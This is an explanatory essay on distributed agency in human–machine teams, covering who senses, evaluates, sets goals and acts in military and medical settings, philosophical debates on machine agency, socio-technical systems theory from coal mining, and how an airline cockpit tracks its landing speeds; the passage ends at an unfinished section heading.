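# Distributed agency in human–machine teams: who sets goals, senses, evaluates and acts

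## What is a human–machine team, and what is spread across it?

A human–machine team is a group of people and technical systems that depend on each other's work to reach a result. Examples include the teams in operating theatres, cockpits and military headquarters. Researchers speak of distributed agency when several members of such a team have the power to affect the result.

In an air-defence unit, for example, a radar detects objects in the air, and its operator reports incoming missiles to the commander. The commander orders an interception, and an anti-missile system fires. The commander's order is based on a belief that came from the operator's report, and the operator could report only what the radar picked up.

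The example comes from Sadjad Soltanzadeh's article "A Metaphysical Account of Agency for Technology Governance" (*AI & Society*, 2024). In the abstract, reproduced in the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Metaphysics of Agency* (2024), he proposes to understand agency as impact. Many philosophers would refuse to call a radar an agent however large its impact, but his breakdown of who contributes what to an interception is useful even if they are right.

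### Agency, teams and systems

Agency here means the power to make a difference to what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, in the widest sense of the word, agency is almost everywhere, because any two things that affect each other also act on each other. Philosophers more often use the word only for intentional action.

People who write about military technology usually define *human* agency, and their definitions are demanding. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark drew up with 49 specialists. It requires that a person understand a system well enough to foresee its effects in the situation at hand, have time to deliberate and decide, and be able to act to change how the system is used. An operator who fully understands the radar but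 has no time to think does not meet this definition.

Authority is the recognised power to decide, veto or override, and it is distinct from agency. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of people who use AI systems in their jobs, locates a system's agency in the role its output plays in the work, and authority in whoever issues the decision that counts. The commander of the air-defence unit has the authority to fire, but on a given night the radar may make a larger difference to whether anyone fires.

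*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own role and who pursue a particular goal. An AI system belongs to the team if it fills a role and its work and that of the other members depend on each other. It need not be a colleague in the social sense, though the word "team" can suggest this. The committee compares such teams with pairs of people and animals, which work well together without the animal being regarded as a person. Calling the group a team also doesn't determine who controls whom, which depends on the mission or the task. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) discusses a stronger version, in which the system joins meetings and even helps to negotiate who does what, but its status is still not a social one and people lead the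 final decision.

Military definitions of a human–machine team tend to include the connections between members as well as the members themselves. The Atlantic Council's 2023 *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (human–machine teaming) gives equal weight to the humans, the machines, the interactions between them and the interfaces they use.

A socio-technical system includes more than a team's members: it is the people, equipment, procedures and organisation considered as a whole. For the air-defence unit, that includes the rules of engagement, the shift pattern and the chain of command as well as the radar. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) explains the need for this wider view. Outcomes arise from algorithms, users, organisations and institutions together, so a more capable algorithm does not by itself make a better system.

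### The four functions

Soltanzadeh names six "channels of impact", the ways a person, device or group can affect what the whole system does. Four of them operate while the team is working: goal setting, sensing (he writes "sensation"), evaluation and action.

| Function | What it contributes | A medical instance | A military instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | The intention that the team should bring something about | A doctor decides that a patient should have surgery | A commander decides that the unit should destroy an approaching object |
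| Sensing | Information about the situation | A scanner and its operator produce images of the patient | A radar and its operator detect the object |
| Evaluation | A reading of what the information means | A specialist examines the images and makes a diagnosis | Software identifies the object as a threat |
| Action | A change in the state of things | A surgeon operates | A missile destroys the object |

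A person can have an effect just by setting a goal, because a referral letter or a spoken order conveys the intention to others. Action requires no intention in this scheme, so the missile acts simply by changing something.

Real cases rarely begin with goal setting, even though it comes first in the list. People form goals in response to what they believe the situation is and what they want it to be, and sensing supplies the first of these. Raw information is of little use to a commander or a surgeon until evaluation turns it into something they can base a decision on. If the radar misses an object, that object never becomes a candidate for interception.

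Setting goals, sensing and evaluating have no effect without action. A medical team can study every test result and agree that the patient needs an operation, but the patient will be no better if nobody operates. Action is the only one of these functions that every team has. What an action means depends on the goal behind it, so cutting through someone's skin can be treatment or assault. Acting also gives the team something new to sense, such as a changed radar picture or different values in the patient's next blood test.

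Passing information from one function to the next is itself a task. The National Academies describe an experiment in which three team members, one of them a computer program, controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could communicate with its human partners in a restricted form of English, but it could not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The people gradually adopted the program's habits, until coordination broke down across the whole team. Each member could more or less do its own job, but the team failed to time its exchanges well.

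### Who holds a function

One team member can perform several functions. The same doctor may read the test results, conclude that the patient needs surgery and then perform it, which combines evaluation, goal setting and action. A radar operator who is expected to judge whether a blip is hostile both senses and evaluates. In the National Academies' example of a cockpit, one member flies and another navigates, while the pilot also commands and makes the final decisions.

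What looks like a single function may also be the work of a smaller team. For example, a surgeon receives one report on a patient, but one group of people and instruments produced the blood results, another made the ultrasound images, and a third compiled the report. All of this work serves as sensing for the surgeon, although the laboratory staff also set their own goals and evaluate their own readings.

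*Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks* (Engen, Pickering and Walland, 2016) describes a case in which sensing is split between a patient and a device. A mobile application for people with chronic conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis would log their movements and send a summary to the clinic. In a small set of interviews, patients said that they did not always remember between appointments how they had felt, and that automatic tracking would help. The paper also discusses the evacuation of a crowded venue, where cameras monitor the crowd, software supports the staff's decisions and floor-level lights show the way out. The evacuees are the people the system is meant to move, but with their phones connected they also become some of its sensors, since they can report what is happening immediately around them.

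A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends but does not itself carry out the decision. The AutoPractices Project notes that the AI-based kind has no universally agreed definition, and *From Tool to Agent* includes systems whose output is already a decision. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes three military uses: organising data from many sensors, finding patterns in past data and estimating what is likely to happen, and advising on a course of action. The first extends sensing and the second is evaluation. The third comes close to goal setting, because a commander who receives a recommended target starts from a goal that has already been proposed.

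The phrases about "the loop" cover much less of this than people tend to assume. In general use, a human in the loop must approve each action, and a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. The US Department of Defense applies the phrases to weapons in its Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. The human is out of the loop if the weapon needs no further human intervention after activation. The commander of the air-defence battery is therefore in the loop if the battery waits for an order, and on the loop if it fires at whatever it identifies as a missile and the commander can only stop it.

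Both phrases describe the end of the sequence. A person can approve every strike and still depend on software for all their information about what is out there. Bode (2026), speaking at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, used the term "nominal human control" for cases in which people appear to perform the important checks but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Her main example was decision-support systems, where operators have the final say over targets but their presence alone does not guarantee that they exercise any judgement.

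### Design and regulation

Soltanzadeh's remaining two channels belong to people who may never meet the team. Design, which he defines broadly to include engineering and manufacture, determines what users can do with a machine and what they must do to make it work. People use simple tools in many unplanned ways, but they mostly use a complex machine for the purpose its designers intended, which they learn from manuals and training. Bode adds that a system's features reflect its makers' choices, often based on value judgments, and that the makers of a machine-learning system include the people who repeatedly label the data.

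Regulation is the deliberate setting of norms, from a medical supervisor's house rules to statutes and treaties. Unspoken cultural expectations also influence decisions, but Soltanzadeh doesn't count them as regulation because nobody sets them deliberately. A rule's effect depends on whether anyone can hold violators responsible and enforce the result.

Much regulation affects the team through the system's design. According to the Congressional Research Service, Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. If a weapon cannot keep an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve the systems the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases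 of urgent military need. If machine learning later changes how a system operates, it must be tested again.

In a comparable case from medicine, a 2016 US law removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the conditions for this exemption. One is that the software should let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it. This gives developers who want to stay outside the device rules a reason to build software that shows that basis. Another condition is that the software supports or advises the professional. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), a program that issues a specific diagnostic or treatment directive does not meet this condition, though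 the post describes the agency's latest reading of it as somewhat confusing.

Rules may also cover one function, such as acting, but not a related one, such as evaluating. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not the software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander.

### Where the team ends

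The equipment does not determine where a team's boundary lies. The radar and its operator form a small team that produces a warning. Together with the commander and the anti-missile system, they form a unit that produces an interception. The unit belongs to an army, and what it shoots down affects the tactics of other units, allied forces and the enemy.

The system under study could be widened indefinitely, but Soltanzadeh warns that someone who looks only at the largest whole, such as an army or an alliance, will have little to say about the person at the screen. He prefers to move between levels and examine the impact of the parts as well as the whole. The right level depends on the question. To find out why a warning came late, it may be enough to study the radar and the operator. If the warning came in good time but no interception followed, the analysis must also include the commander,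 and perhaps the headquarters above.

The boundary can also move back in time, to take in the designers and regulators whose work was finished before the shift began. The AutoPractices Project uses a life cycle of nine stages for military AI, which need not follow one another in a straight line:

1. the period before development
2. research and development
3. procurement
4. testing
5. training and the fitting of system to user
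6. political and strategic considerations
7. command at the operational level
8. tactical use
9. review, reuse or retirement

The radar, the operator and the missile all appear in the eighth stage. Bode argues against treating use in isolation from the earlier stages, and she recommends written records and feedback channels that link a system's operators with the people who worked on those stages.

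As machines do more, it becomes more important to examine the human decisions made beforehand. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, argues that as autonomy rises, human judgement moves into system design and policy, leaving less deliberation at the moment of action. At intermediate levels of autonomy, operators choose among options that a machine has already narrowed down. At higher levels, the system acts within limits that people set in advance. If that is right, an inquiry into an interception by a highly automated air-defence unit would miss many of the human decisions behind it if it interviewed only the crew on duty.

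## Can a machine, or a whole team, be an agent?

Everyone agrees that the radar in the air-defence unit affects what the commander does, but they disagree about whether having an effect is enough to make it an agent. Many philosophers also require intentions. Others require only abilities that some machines and organisations have. Several sociologists and philosophers of technology think that agency arises between people and machines.

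### Acting from intentions

On the standard view in the philosophy of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an event is an action only if someone did it intentionally under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because turning on the light was intentional. Similarly, if a commander orders the unit to shoot down what looks like a missile and it is actually an airliner, destroying the airliner is the commander's unintentional action. It is not an action of the anti-missile system, because the system intended nothing under any description.

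Davidson also explained what makes an action intentional. Mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, must make the action look reasonable to the agent and must cause it in the right way. The second condition excludes accidents caused by the desire itself. If a surgeon wants a patient dead, and the thought is so upsetting that the scalpel slips and kills the patient, the desire has caused the death but the surgeon has not killed the patient intentionally.

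Most defenders of this theory think that an agent must really have such mental states, not just behave in ways we can predict by talking as if it had them. Davidson believed that only creatures with language could have these states. Machines now produce fluent language, but John Searle argued in 1980 that correct output from a program is no evidence of understanding. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese produces correct Chinese answers by following written rules, but understands none of the answers. If Searle is right, machines are tools and the agents are the people who make and use them.

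A common objection is that the theory demands too much, since simple organisms seem to act without mental representations, and people often do too. Defenders can reply that the theory describes only intentional agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. This answers the objection but weakens the case for calling every machine a mere tool, because the theory then shows only that machines lack intentional agency.

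### Abilities that a machine or a group could have

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines agency without referring to minds. An agent must respond to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), be able to change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

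A thermostat that learns a household's habits meets all three conditions at the family's level, because they see it respond to the temperature, start the heating before anyone is up, and revise its schedule after a few weeks. An engineer who reads its code sees a fixed rule for revising the schedule, so at that level the thermostat is not adaptable. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends largely on who chooses the level, and a manufacturer facing a complaint would have a reason to choose the family's.

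Floridi and Sanders treat morality similarly, as a threshold on what an observer can measure, such as a maximum dose for a drug pump. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it, but neither verdict implies that the agent is responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also raises the question of whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

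Christian List and Philip Pettit apply a capacity view to organisations in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group is an agent if it has its own view of how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Their main argument that a group can have its own view comes from voting. Suppose three doctors should recommend surgery only if the tumour is operable and the patient is strong enough. One doctor believes both conditions are met, another believes only that the tumour is operable, and the third only that the patient is strong enough. A majority believes each condition is met, yet two of the three doctors oppose surgery.

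A panel that follows the majority on every question therefore contradicts itself. It could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows from those votes, but it would then recommend surgery against the wishes of most of its members. The arithmetic is the same if one of the three votes comes from diagnostic software, so a team could be an agent in this sense even if the software in it is not. A battery that applies the same rules of engagement every night is more plausibly an agent in this sense than an emergency team that works together for an hour.

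Sven Nyholm grants machines a limited kind of agency. "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018) discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which pursue goals in a narrow domain according to rules, while people supervise and can stop them. Nyholm regards this as a collaboration in which the human partner sets the goal and has authority, even if the machine does most of the work. This description fits an autopilot with an attentive crew well, but it fits less well when the supervisors lack the time or information to intervene, as in the cases that Bode calls nominal human control.

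### Agency between people and things

Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who helped to found actor-network theory, dropped the requirement that an actor have intentions. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs is an actor, including a door closer or a list. His reason was methodological, since sociologists who decide in advance that only humans with intentions can act will never find out what the door closer contributes. He also distinguished intermediaries, whose output is predictable from their input, from mediators, which change what they pass on. A cable that carries the radar signal is an intermediary, while software that selects which objects to display is a mediator.

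The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that agency belongs to the combination of people and technology. His example in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan that can reveal a disorder makes the fetus a possible patient, and the expectant parents have to decide what to do about the result. Even refusing the scan becomes a choice. Neither the parents nor the scanner could have created this situation alone.

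The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer share Latour's wish to study what people and machines do before deciding which of them act, but they think that he flattens the differences. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, describes the graded model that the two published in 2002. They adapted it from Anthony Giddens, who distinguished between producing a difference, having other options, and being able to explain what one did. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer treat these as levels of agency, so that something can reach the lowest without reaching the others. Applied to a simple thermostat, an autopilot and a pilot, the model gives roughly this result:

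| Level | Thermostat | Autopilot | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality: bringing about a change | Turns the heating on | Changes the aircraft's course | Changes the aircraft's course |
| Contingency: being able to do otherwise | Hardly at all, since the setting and the temperature fix the outcome | Selects corrections to height, speed and direction as conditions change | Can divert, revise the plan or switch off the autopilot |
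| Intentionality: acting from intentions | None; a mechanical description explains everything it does | Only in the sense that people may describe it as trying to hold a course | Acts for reasons and can state them |

There are also degrees within each level. Contingency, for example, ranges from choosing among preset options to generating new actions. People don't always operate at the top of the scale. A bank clerk who counts out notes by routine may be doing no more than a cash machine does. Rammert suggests that only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions, but he describes no measurement behind the figure.

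The most contentious level is the highest, where Rammert includes software that people control or interpret in terms of beliefs and intentions. A follower of Davidson would reply that describing a program as if it had intentions does not give it any. Rammert's model is more persuasive about the difference between a thermostat and an autopilot, which the standard view does not distinguish because neither has intentions.

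Rammert also asks who flies two hundred tourists to Tenerife, and answers that the whole constellation of people, machines and programs does, rather than the pilot alone. The autopilot flies the plane for most of the journey, controllers on the ground help to prevent collisions, and the airline planned the route and the departure time. An automatic landing system sometimes even restricts the pilot's ability to intervene. Rammert recommends this way of speaking only where advanced technology and human work are closely interwoven, so it would not apply to a carpenter with a hammer.

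### Agency as impact

Soltanzadeh rejects the idea that agency is a capacity. He argues first that many of the relevant capacities do not belong to individuals. An operator and a radar together can form judgments that neither could form alone, so a rule that every outcome must be traced to one human may be impossible to satisfy. He adds that working with machines can erode the capacities that human supervisors are meant to bring, as when people rely too much on an algorithm's output or lose skills they no longer practise. Finally, he argues that an operator who can stay alert can also get tired or frightened, so giving someone a job because they can stay alert does not guarantee that they will do so.

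These arguments count against rules that treat a person's presence as a guarantee of good judgement, but they are less convincing as arguments about what agency is. A defender of the capacity view can say that the tired operator still has the capacity but is not using it, and that the operator who has lost skills has lost some of the capacity too. Anyone who objects to the loss of skills also assumes that the capacity mattered.

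He instead defines agents as things whose impact plays a role in the activities of those who attribute agency to them. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way is not an agent, because the collision makes no difference to anything people do. An alien hermit who spends a lifetime in thought and affects nobody is not an agent either, although the hermit would be one on a capacity view.

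Agency therefore varies with use. An ultrasound system is an agent in a diagnosis if the doctor relies on its image, but not if the doctor disregards the image and makes the diagnosis from other evidence. Similarly, a technician has more agency at a company that adopts their ideas about responsible design than at one that ignores them.

Soltanzadeh agrees with Latour and Verbeek that agency depends on relations. But he finds in both of them the view that agency belongs only to the combination and never to its parts, which he calls the "hybrid-agency thesis" and rejects. He objects that such combinations have no natural boundary. The radar and its operator belong to a unit, the unit to an army, and the army to an alliance, so each would lose its agency to the next larger combination. He also argues that the thesis is of little use to the law, which has to hold individuals liable for wrongdoing.

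He solves this by arguing that agency requires relations but that the related things can themselves have agency, at several levels at once. The radar, the radar with its operator and the whole unit can therefore all be agents. These levels have no natural upper limit either, but an investigator can now stop at any of them without denying agency to the parts.

The point about liability shows that the hybrid thesis is inconvenient, which does not make it false. Soltanzadeh can accept this because he doesn't claim to have discovered what agency really is. He wants a concept that helps explain how people and machines interact and helps regulate technology, and he asks readers to judge it by how well it does both.

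### Does the concept exclude enough?

Soltanzadeh accepts that a die is an agent when someone rolls it to decide what to wear or where to go. Fog that closes an airport would presumably be an agent too. The concept still excludes an ignored scan, a broken instrument and a colleague nobody listens to. Excluding them could be useful in an investigation, since an organisation chart might list all three as contributors.

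However, the word "agent" alone does not distinguish a die from a diagnostic program. A different patient could have changed the program's output but not how the die fell. A hospital deciding what to rely on needs to know this, and it is a fact about what the program can do. Soltanzadeh allows that capacities are relevant when they lead to an impact, and he distinguishes between sensing, evaluation and the other functions. But the analysis then depends mostly on those distinctions, and calling something an agent mainly means that it belongs in the analysis.

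Equipment on standby is a harder case. A heart monitor whose alarm never sounds during the night still has an impact if nurses leave the room because they rely on it. A backup monitor that nobody knows about has no impact, so it is not an agent that night, although it would be decisive if the first one failed. A safety inspector would want to know about both monitors.

Soltanzadeh is also unclear about whether anyone has to notice the impact. He writes that an agent is an agent because it is perceived as one, but his criterion is whether it plays a role in people's activities. Software that removes slow-moving objects from the radar picture without telling the operator would meet this criterion, even though the operator doesn't perceive it. The criterion is a better guide for regulation than perception is, because people are least able to correct an influence they are unaware of.

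### Agency as a social relation

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, also reject the idea that agency is a property of an individual, and they object to measuring it in degrees. They see agency as a status that people grant to one another, and sometimes to machines, when they hold each other or the machines answerable for their actions. They borrow two dimensions of agency, flexibility and accountability, from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the agent and recognise its rights and duties.

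Timaite and Castelle applied this scheme to six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control and design, but none included rights or praise and blame. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of several interacting programs, included duties.

They also report an experiment by Fabian Anicker and a colleague in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. This is evidence that people disagree about machine agency, but it does not establish that being an agent is just a matter of being seen as one. If it were, it would be hard to call anyone's view mistaken. Timaite and Castelle say that language models are agents for the safety researchers who treat them as capable of scheming, but also that today's "AI agents" have little actual agency. They can hold both views only if some attributions count for more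 than others.

They seem to argue that machine agency becomes coherent when people or the law consistently hold the machine accountable. They cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate within set limits. This makes agency partly a matter of institutions, which is why they worry that a company could more easily avoid blame when something goes wrong by presenting its product as an independent agent. They similarly object that Latour's generous use of the term "agency" can deflect attention from the people who hold power.

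In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) use "co-agency" to mean action that people and machines produce together. Their example is Noah, a boy whose careful hand-washing during the COVID-19 pandemic became a compulsion. A wristband measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use techniques to resist the urge to wash. The case is a condensed illustration based on two research projects, so it shows what co-agency means but does not test whether the idea explains more than competing ideas.

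The difference between automatic and purposeful behaviour doesn't match the difference between machine and human. Noah's washing has become automatic, whereas responding to the wristband takes deliberate effort, and the wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it learns from use. The participants' goals can change too. If the family learns from the signals which situations upset Noah and starts to avoid them, his therapists will have to respond, because avoidance would reinforce his anxiety.

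Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reserve intentions for humans and locate accountability in the triad of users, designers and computational artefacts. Kropp and Renner think this view overlooks how often people behave automatically, but they do not treat humans and machines as equals either. They say that people generally give the human "head status" and the tool "complement status", and that people or organisations always authorise the use of AI. Their claim that technology cannot change itself is difficult to reconcile with Noah's wristband, which adjusts its thresholds. Their point about authorisation is stronger, because someone decided to give him the wristband, whatever it learns afterwards.

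### What depends on the answer

An investigator's concept of agency affects where they look. If the air-defence unit has destroyed an airliner, an investigator who holds the standard view will begin with the commander's reasons and treat the software as part of the explanation for a false belief. One who thinks of agency as impact will list the software alongside the commander and ask how much each contributed. Both can discover the same facts, but the first is more likely to stop too soon, at the person who gave the order, while the second may identify many contributors and lose sight of who could have refused.

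It also affects which rules seem adequate. The capacity view supports requiring a competent human to be involved. Soltanzadeh doubts that this is enough and would also look for human influence in design and regulation. Timaite and Castelle favour licensing, in which a public authority decides what a system may do and who answers for it.

Classifying a radar as an agent does not change how many missiles it misses or how often its operator accepts a false alarm. Nor does it make the radar liable. Floridi and Sanders separate agency from responsibility, and Soltanzadeh leaves open how the two are connected. A radar and a whole air-defence unit are both agents in the broad sense of having the power to make a difference, which does not require intentions of their own. On any of these views, the radar supplies the commander with information, so it is possible to trace who senses, evaluates, sets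 goals and acts without first deciding which of them are agents.

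## Why study the whole work system rather than its members?

Socio-technical systems theory developed from a 1951 study of British coal mining by Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Britain had nationalised its mines and was mechanising them. Trist later recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity did not keep pace with the machinery, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent and men were leaving for factory work. He and Bamforth traced these troubles to how mechanisation had changed the miners' dependence on one another, a change that is hard to see by studying the machines or individual miners.

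### Shifts in a coal mine

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal and largely managed themselves. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy". Longwall mining replaced these groups with dozens of men working along one long coal face. Typically, one shift undercut the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and a third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man had a single task, and supervisors took over coordination.

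The shifts depended on each other but worked at different times of day. When one shift fell behind or set the roof supports badly, the next had to deal with the consequences. Each group's pay depended on its own task, so it had little reason to prevent trouble for the others. Supervisors tried to make up for the lost cooperation by putting pressure on the workers.

Bamforth had also seen an alternative on a visit to his old colliery in Yorkshire. The men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, swapped tasks and shifts and needed very little supervision, although their work was mechanised. Few were absent, accidents were rare and output was high. Trist concluded that the machinery did not determine how the men had to be organised, and that a mine's social and technical arrangements should be designed together. However, the Haighmoor faces were shorter than a normal longwall, so the layout may have contributed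 to the good results.

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues report a later, better-controlled comparison of two longwalls in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. The "conventional" longwall kept the tasks separate, while the men on the "composite" one rotated between tasks and shifts.

| | Conventional longwall | Composite longwall |
|---|---|---|
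| Workforce | 38 men in 14 separately paid groups | 41 men in one group with equally shared pay |
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the coal-filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential, allowing for differences in haulage | 78% | 95% |

Most of the wasted time on the conventional longwall went on work that one group had made for another. The men who shovelled coal left an average of 11 per cent of it behind, and the next shift had to clear it before moving the conveyors. The next shift did not object, because they were paid for the extra work. A group that finished early could not start the next task because it belonged to another group, whereas on the composite longwall the men carried on with whatever came next.

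This comparison covered only two faces, and Trist and colleagues expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones. The two longwalls also differed in both pay and organisation, so we cannot tell from the figures which mattered more. A second comparison, between two composite longwalls with the same pay agreement, helps a little. The longwall that rotated its men more freely extracted two to three percentage points more of the available coal and lost 8 per cent of its shifts to absence, against 10 per cent on the other. Rotation seems to have helped, but shared pay and the freedom to start the next task may explain much of the larger gap in the first comparison.

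### Who should set goals and correct errors

Socio-technical theorists aim for joint optimisation, which Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, explains as giving the social and technical systems equal weight whenever possible. A machine that cuts coal faster may not increase output if introducing it breaks up the groups that used to prevent delays. Despite its name, joint optimisation has no formula for weighing output against job satisfaction, and Trist listed the criteria for a good match between the two systems among the things still to be found.

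Joint optimisation implies that the employer's production target cannot be the only goal. Workers also want things from their work, such as variety and a say in decisions, and a design that ignores these is incomplete.

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the approach into nine design principles in 1976. The best known is minimal critical specification, which means that designers should specify only what is essential. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains that this keeps options open for future workers and unforeseen events. According to Mumford, people often take the principle to mean that management gives a group clear objectives and lets the group decide how to achieve them. On the composite longwalls, for example, management decided which jobs needed doing and the men decided who did them. The organisation therefore sets the overall goal,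 while the team sets many of the intermediate ones.

Cherns also wanted the group that experiences a problem to correct it, as close as possible to where it started. This requires members to have skills beyond their own jobs, because a man who can only shovel coal cannot help when the drilling is late. It also requires information, which Cherns thought should go first to the people who can act on it. Mumford distinguishes groups that have the authority to decide but lack the means from groups that have both. A radar crew, for example, would lack the means if it were allowed to cancel a false alarm but could not see the data behind it.

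The difficulty with minimal specification is deciding what is essential to specify. Miners can choose who shovels each day with little risk to anyone, but two pilots could crash the aircraft if each chose their own way to set the landing speed.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and licensed pilot, observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. His 1995 paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* is a standard example of distributed cognition, which studies remembering, computing and deciding as processes spread across people and tools.

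An airliner that slows to land must extend its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces at the front and back of the wing, or the wing will stop producing enough lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs new speeds for each landing.

Hutchins follows the speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, systems and checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is relatively little else to do, the pilot not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet to the card for 122,000. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. It also gives a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.

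The pilot not flying places the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying reads them back. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft begins to slow. When the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying asks for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks that the speed is right for that setting and moves the lever.

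On final approach, both pilots check that the markers on the two dials match each other and the card. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out the height, the difference from the planned approach speed and the rate of descent. Once the final flaps are set, this pilot also calls out the speed whenever it is more than five knots off target.

Neither pilot has to know which speeds go with 122,000 pounds, because the card lists them. They also don't have to remember 227 for 15 minutes, because the marker stays where they put it. They compare the aircraft's speed with the limit by checking whether the needle is near the marker. The call-outs let the pilot flying hear about the speed while looking at something else.

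Hutchins therefore objects to calling the markers a memory aid, since they don't improve a pilot's memory. The crew stores information in the cockpit and later uses it to organise what they do, which he calls the cockpit's memory. The pilots' own memories are part of it, but someone who understood them perfectly would still not understand how the crew gets the speeds right.

Regulators or airlines prescribe nearly all of this procedure, so it is very far from minimal specification. The crew can still catch its own errors within minutes, without a supervisor. Evidently, a team can correct errors where they arise even when it is not free to choose its method.

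Pilots still find uses for equipment that its designers did not foresee. An orange marker on the airspeed dial shows the target speed. Engineers made its base about ten knots wide so that it would be easy to find without hiding too much of the scale. Pilots use the base as a ruler, because if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target.

This copying protects against some errors but can spread others. If a pilot chooses the wrong card, both dials can match it and still be wrong. Only comparing the card with the weight display, a few inches above the card's usual place, would reveal the mistake. Defense Daily's *Transcription Mistake Led to Tailstrike Accident* describes a related error before a take-off from Auckland in 2003. Someone had entered a 2 instead of a 3 on the speed card, and the aircraft's tail struck the runway.

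Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set its landing speeds, and he calls his account somewhat stylised. His account explains the procedure's successes better than its failures. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that the account also does not adequately describe the cockpit as a joint cognitive system, a single unit of people and machines that keeps control of a situation.

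### Does everyone need to know the same things?

The two pilots attend to different things, so their knowledge of the situation differs. In the most influential account of such knowledge, published in 1995, Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. In her account, all of this happens in individual minds, and a team has good awareness if each member has the awareness their own job requires.

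In their 2006 theory of distributed situation awareness, Neville Stanton and colleagues treat awareness as a property of the whole system, made up of task-relevant knowledge held by different people and devices. The members' knowledge must be compatible but need not be identical. In an air-defence unit, for example, the radar operator may know an object's height and speed while the commander knows which friendly flights are due. They must be talking about the same object, and the flight schedule must reach whoever is about to classify that object as hostile.

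Endsley does not require identical knowledge either, only that team members share the same picture where their jobs overlap. The disagreement is about whether anything other than a person can be aware. Endsley objects that a display only contains information, and that awareness requires somebody to take it in. A flight schedule on a screen that nobody reads will not save the airliner, so her objection seems right, at least about the word "awareness".

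Stanton's theory is still useful for finding what went wrong. Endsley's method pauses a simulation and asks each participant what they know. This could reveal that the commander did not know about the airliner, but not necessarily that the schedule was on a screen in the next room. Stanton and colleagues instead map knowledge and communication as a network, which can show where the information stopped being passed on. An investigator would want both methods, because a message that arrived may not have been understood.

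### Does the whole system think?

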